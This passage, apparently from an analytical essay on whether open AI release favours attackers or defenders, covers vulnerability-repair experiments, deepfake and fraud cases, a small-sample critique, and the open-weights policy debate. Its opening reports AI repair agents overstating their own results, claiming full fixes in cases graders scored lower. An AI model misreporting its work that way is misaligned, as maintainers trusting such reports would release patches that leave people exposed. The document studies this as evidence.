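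Heldt and colleagues also tried other exploits once an agent had stopped the original one. At least one worked in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. Some of these tests examined unfinished repairs, which raises the figure. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's new code and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, although a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker.

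The agents' reports on their own work were unreliable. In nine of the 12 cases where an agent reported fully repairing one of the unpublished flaws, the graders gave the repair less than full marks. A maintainer who trusted such reports would release patches that leave people exposed. Human review should catch many of the failures, but reviewers are already short of time.

### How far can five cases be trusted?

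Five cases cannot separate the effects of eight features. Suppose someone decided each score by tossing a coin, with only "yes" and "no" allowed. The chance that a particular feature would perfectly divide the two better cases from the three worse ones, in either direction, is 2 in 32. With eight features, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%.

Scores such as "partly" make it even easier to find a pattern. The features also tend to occur together. Banks can act centrally, they bear some of the cost, and their payment checks don't depend on the voice, so we can't tell from the fall in fraud which of these mattered most.

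Six of the eight features appear in some form in Swire's work or in Shevlane and Dafoe's, so nobody invented them to fit the later evidence. The other two, whether defenders need the model's weights and whether the defence is built into the model, come from the cases. Hindsight also affects the scoring, because the results were known before anyone filled in the table.

The cases also overlap. Stable Diffusion matters in three of them, and watermarking is a defence against several harms. The results use different measures. Fraud is measured by losses in pounds, detectors by error rates, and sexual deepfakes by counts that depend on where people look. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that even within cybersecurity there is probably no way to define a single balance between attack and defence, because the term can refer to damage, difficulty or cost.

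The features also do not show that closed release would have done better, since some hosted voice-cloning services had few safeguards. A company that hosts a model can apply safeguards to all its users, but it may not have a reason to.

A fairer test would score new problems before anyone knows the result. For example, the features suggest that insurers should cope fairly well with AI-generated photographs of car damage, because they pay for false claims and can demand an inspection. Victims of fake profiles on dating sites should do worse, because they bear most of the loss, not the site. If insurers' losses rose sharply while dating fraud fell sharply, that would be evidence against this explanation.

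### Arguments from supporters and critics

Supporters of openness can cite *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), which argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. Skilled teams could already break into almost any organisation using older methods, so AI may help them less than it helps defenders. Saxe also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years without transforming attackers' methods.

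Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* says that open development spreads the work of finding, checking, coordinating and distributing fixes across many people. When only one vendor can see and repair the code, that vendor is a single point of failure. After the attack on Hugging Face, ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argued that defenders should base their work on open models, because the best closed systems were either unreleased or restricted to approved organisations.

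But defenders' resources are not where the need is greatest. A technology company's spare computing power doesn't help a hospital install updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails. The argument also applies only to software. Defenders' greater numbers don't help the target of a sexual deepfake, because one classmate with a laptop can make the picture.

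Much of Saxe's case also supports wider access to hosted models, which he favours. He argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models because the developers monitor and block attackers. If he is right, a hosted model gives defenders an advantage that they lose when its weights become public. But some attackers have used hosted models, including the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught using Claude Code.

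Critics' best argument is that an abuser can keep a released generator for ever, while many of the defences that release produces, such as detectors and cloaks, go out of date as generators change. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that tests before release may be better at revealing risks than at ruling them out, so a developer may not know that a release was a mistake until it is too late to reverse.

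This argument became prominent in 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

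Supporters of open release can answer that its permanence matters less when attackers already have a substitute, and that closed models can also do harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and according to Perrigo, OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days. This argument is good when attackers are well equipped, but much weaker for the casual abusers who make many sexual deepfakes.

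Neither side has shown that equal access favours defenders. In the mathematical model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), defenders benefit when their AI model is better than the attackers', but not when both sides' models improve equally. Public release and a complete embargo both leave the two sides level, and only early access gives defenders a lead. In Commey's calculations, this lead helps little if defenders deploy their protection slowly.
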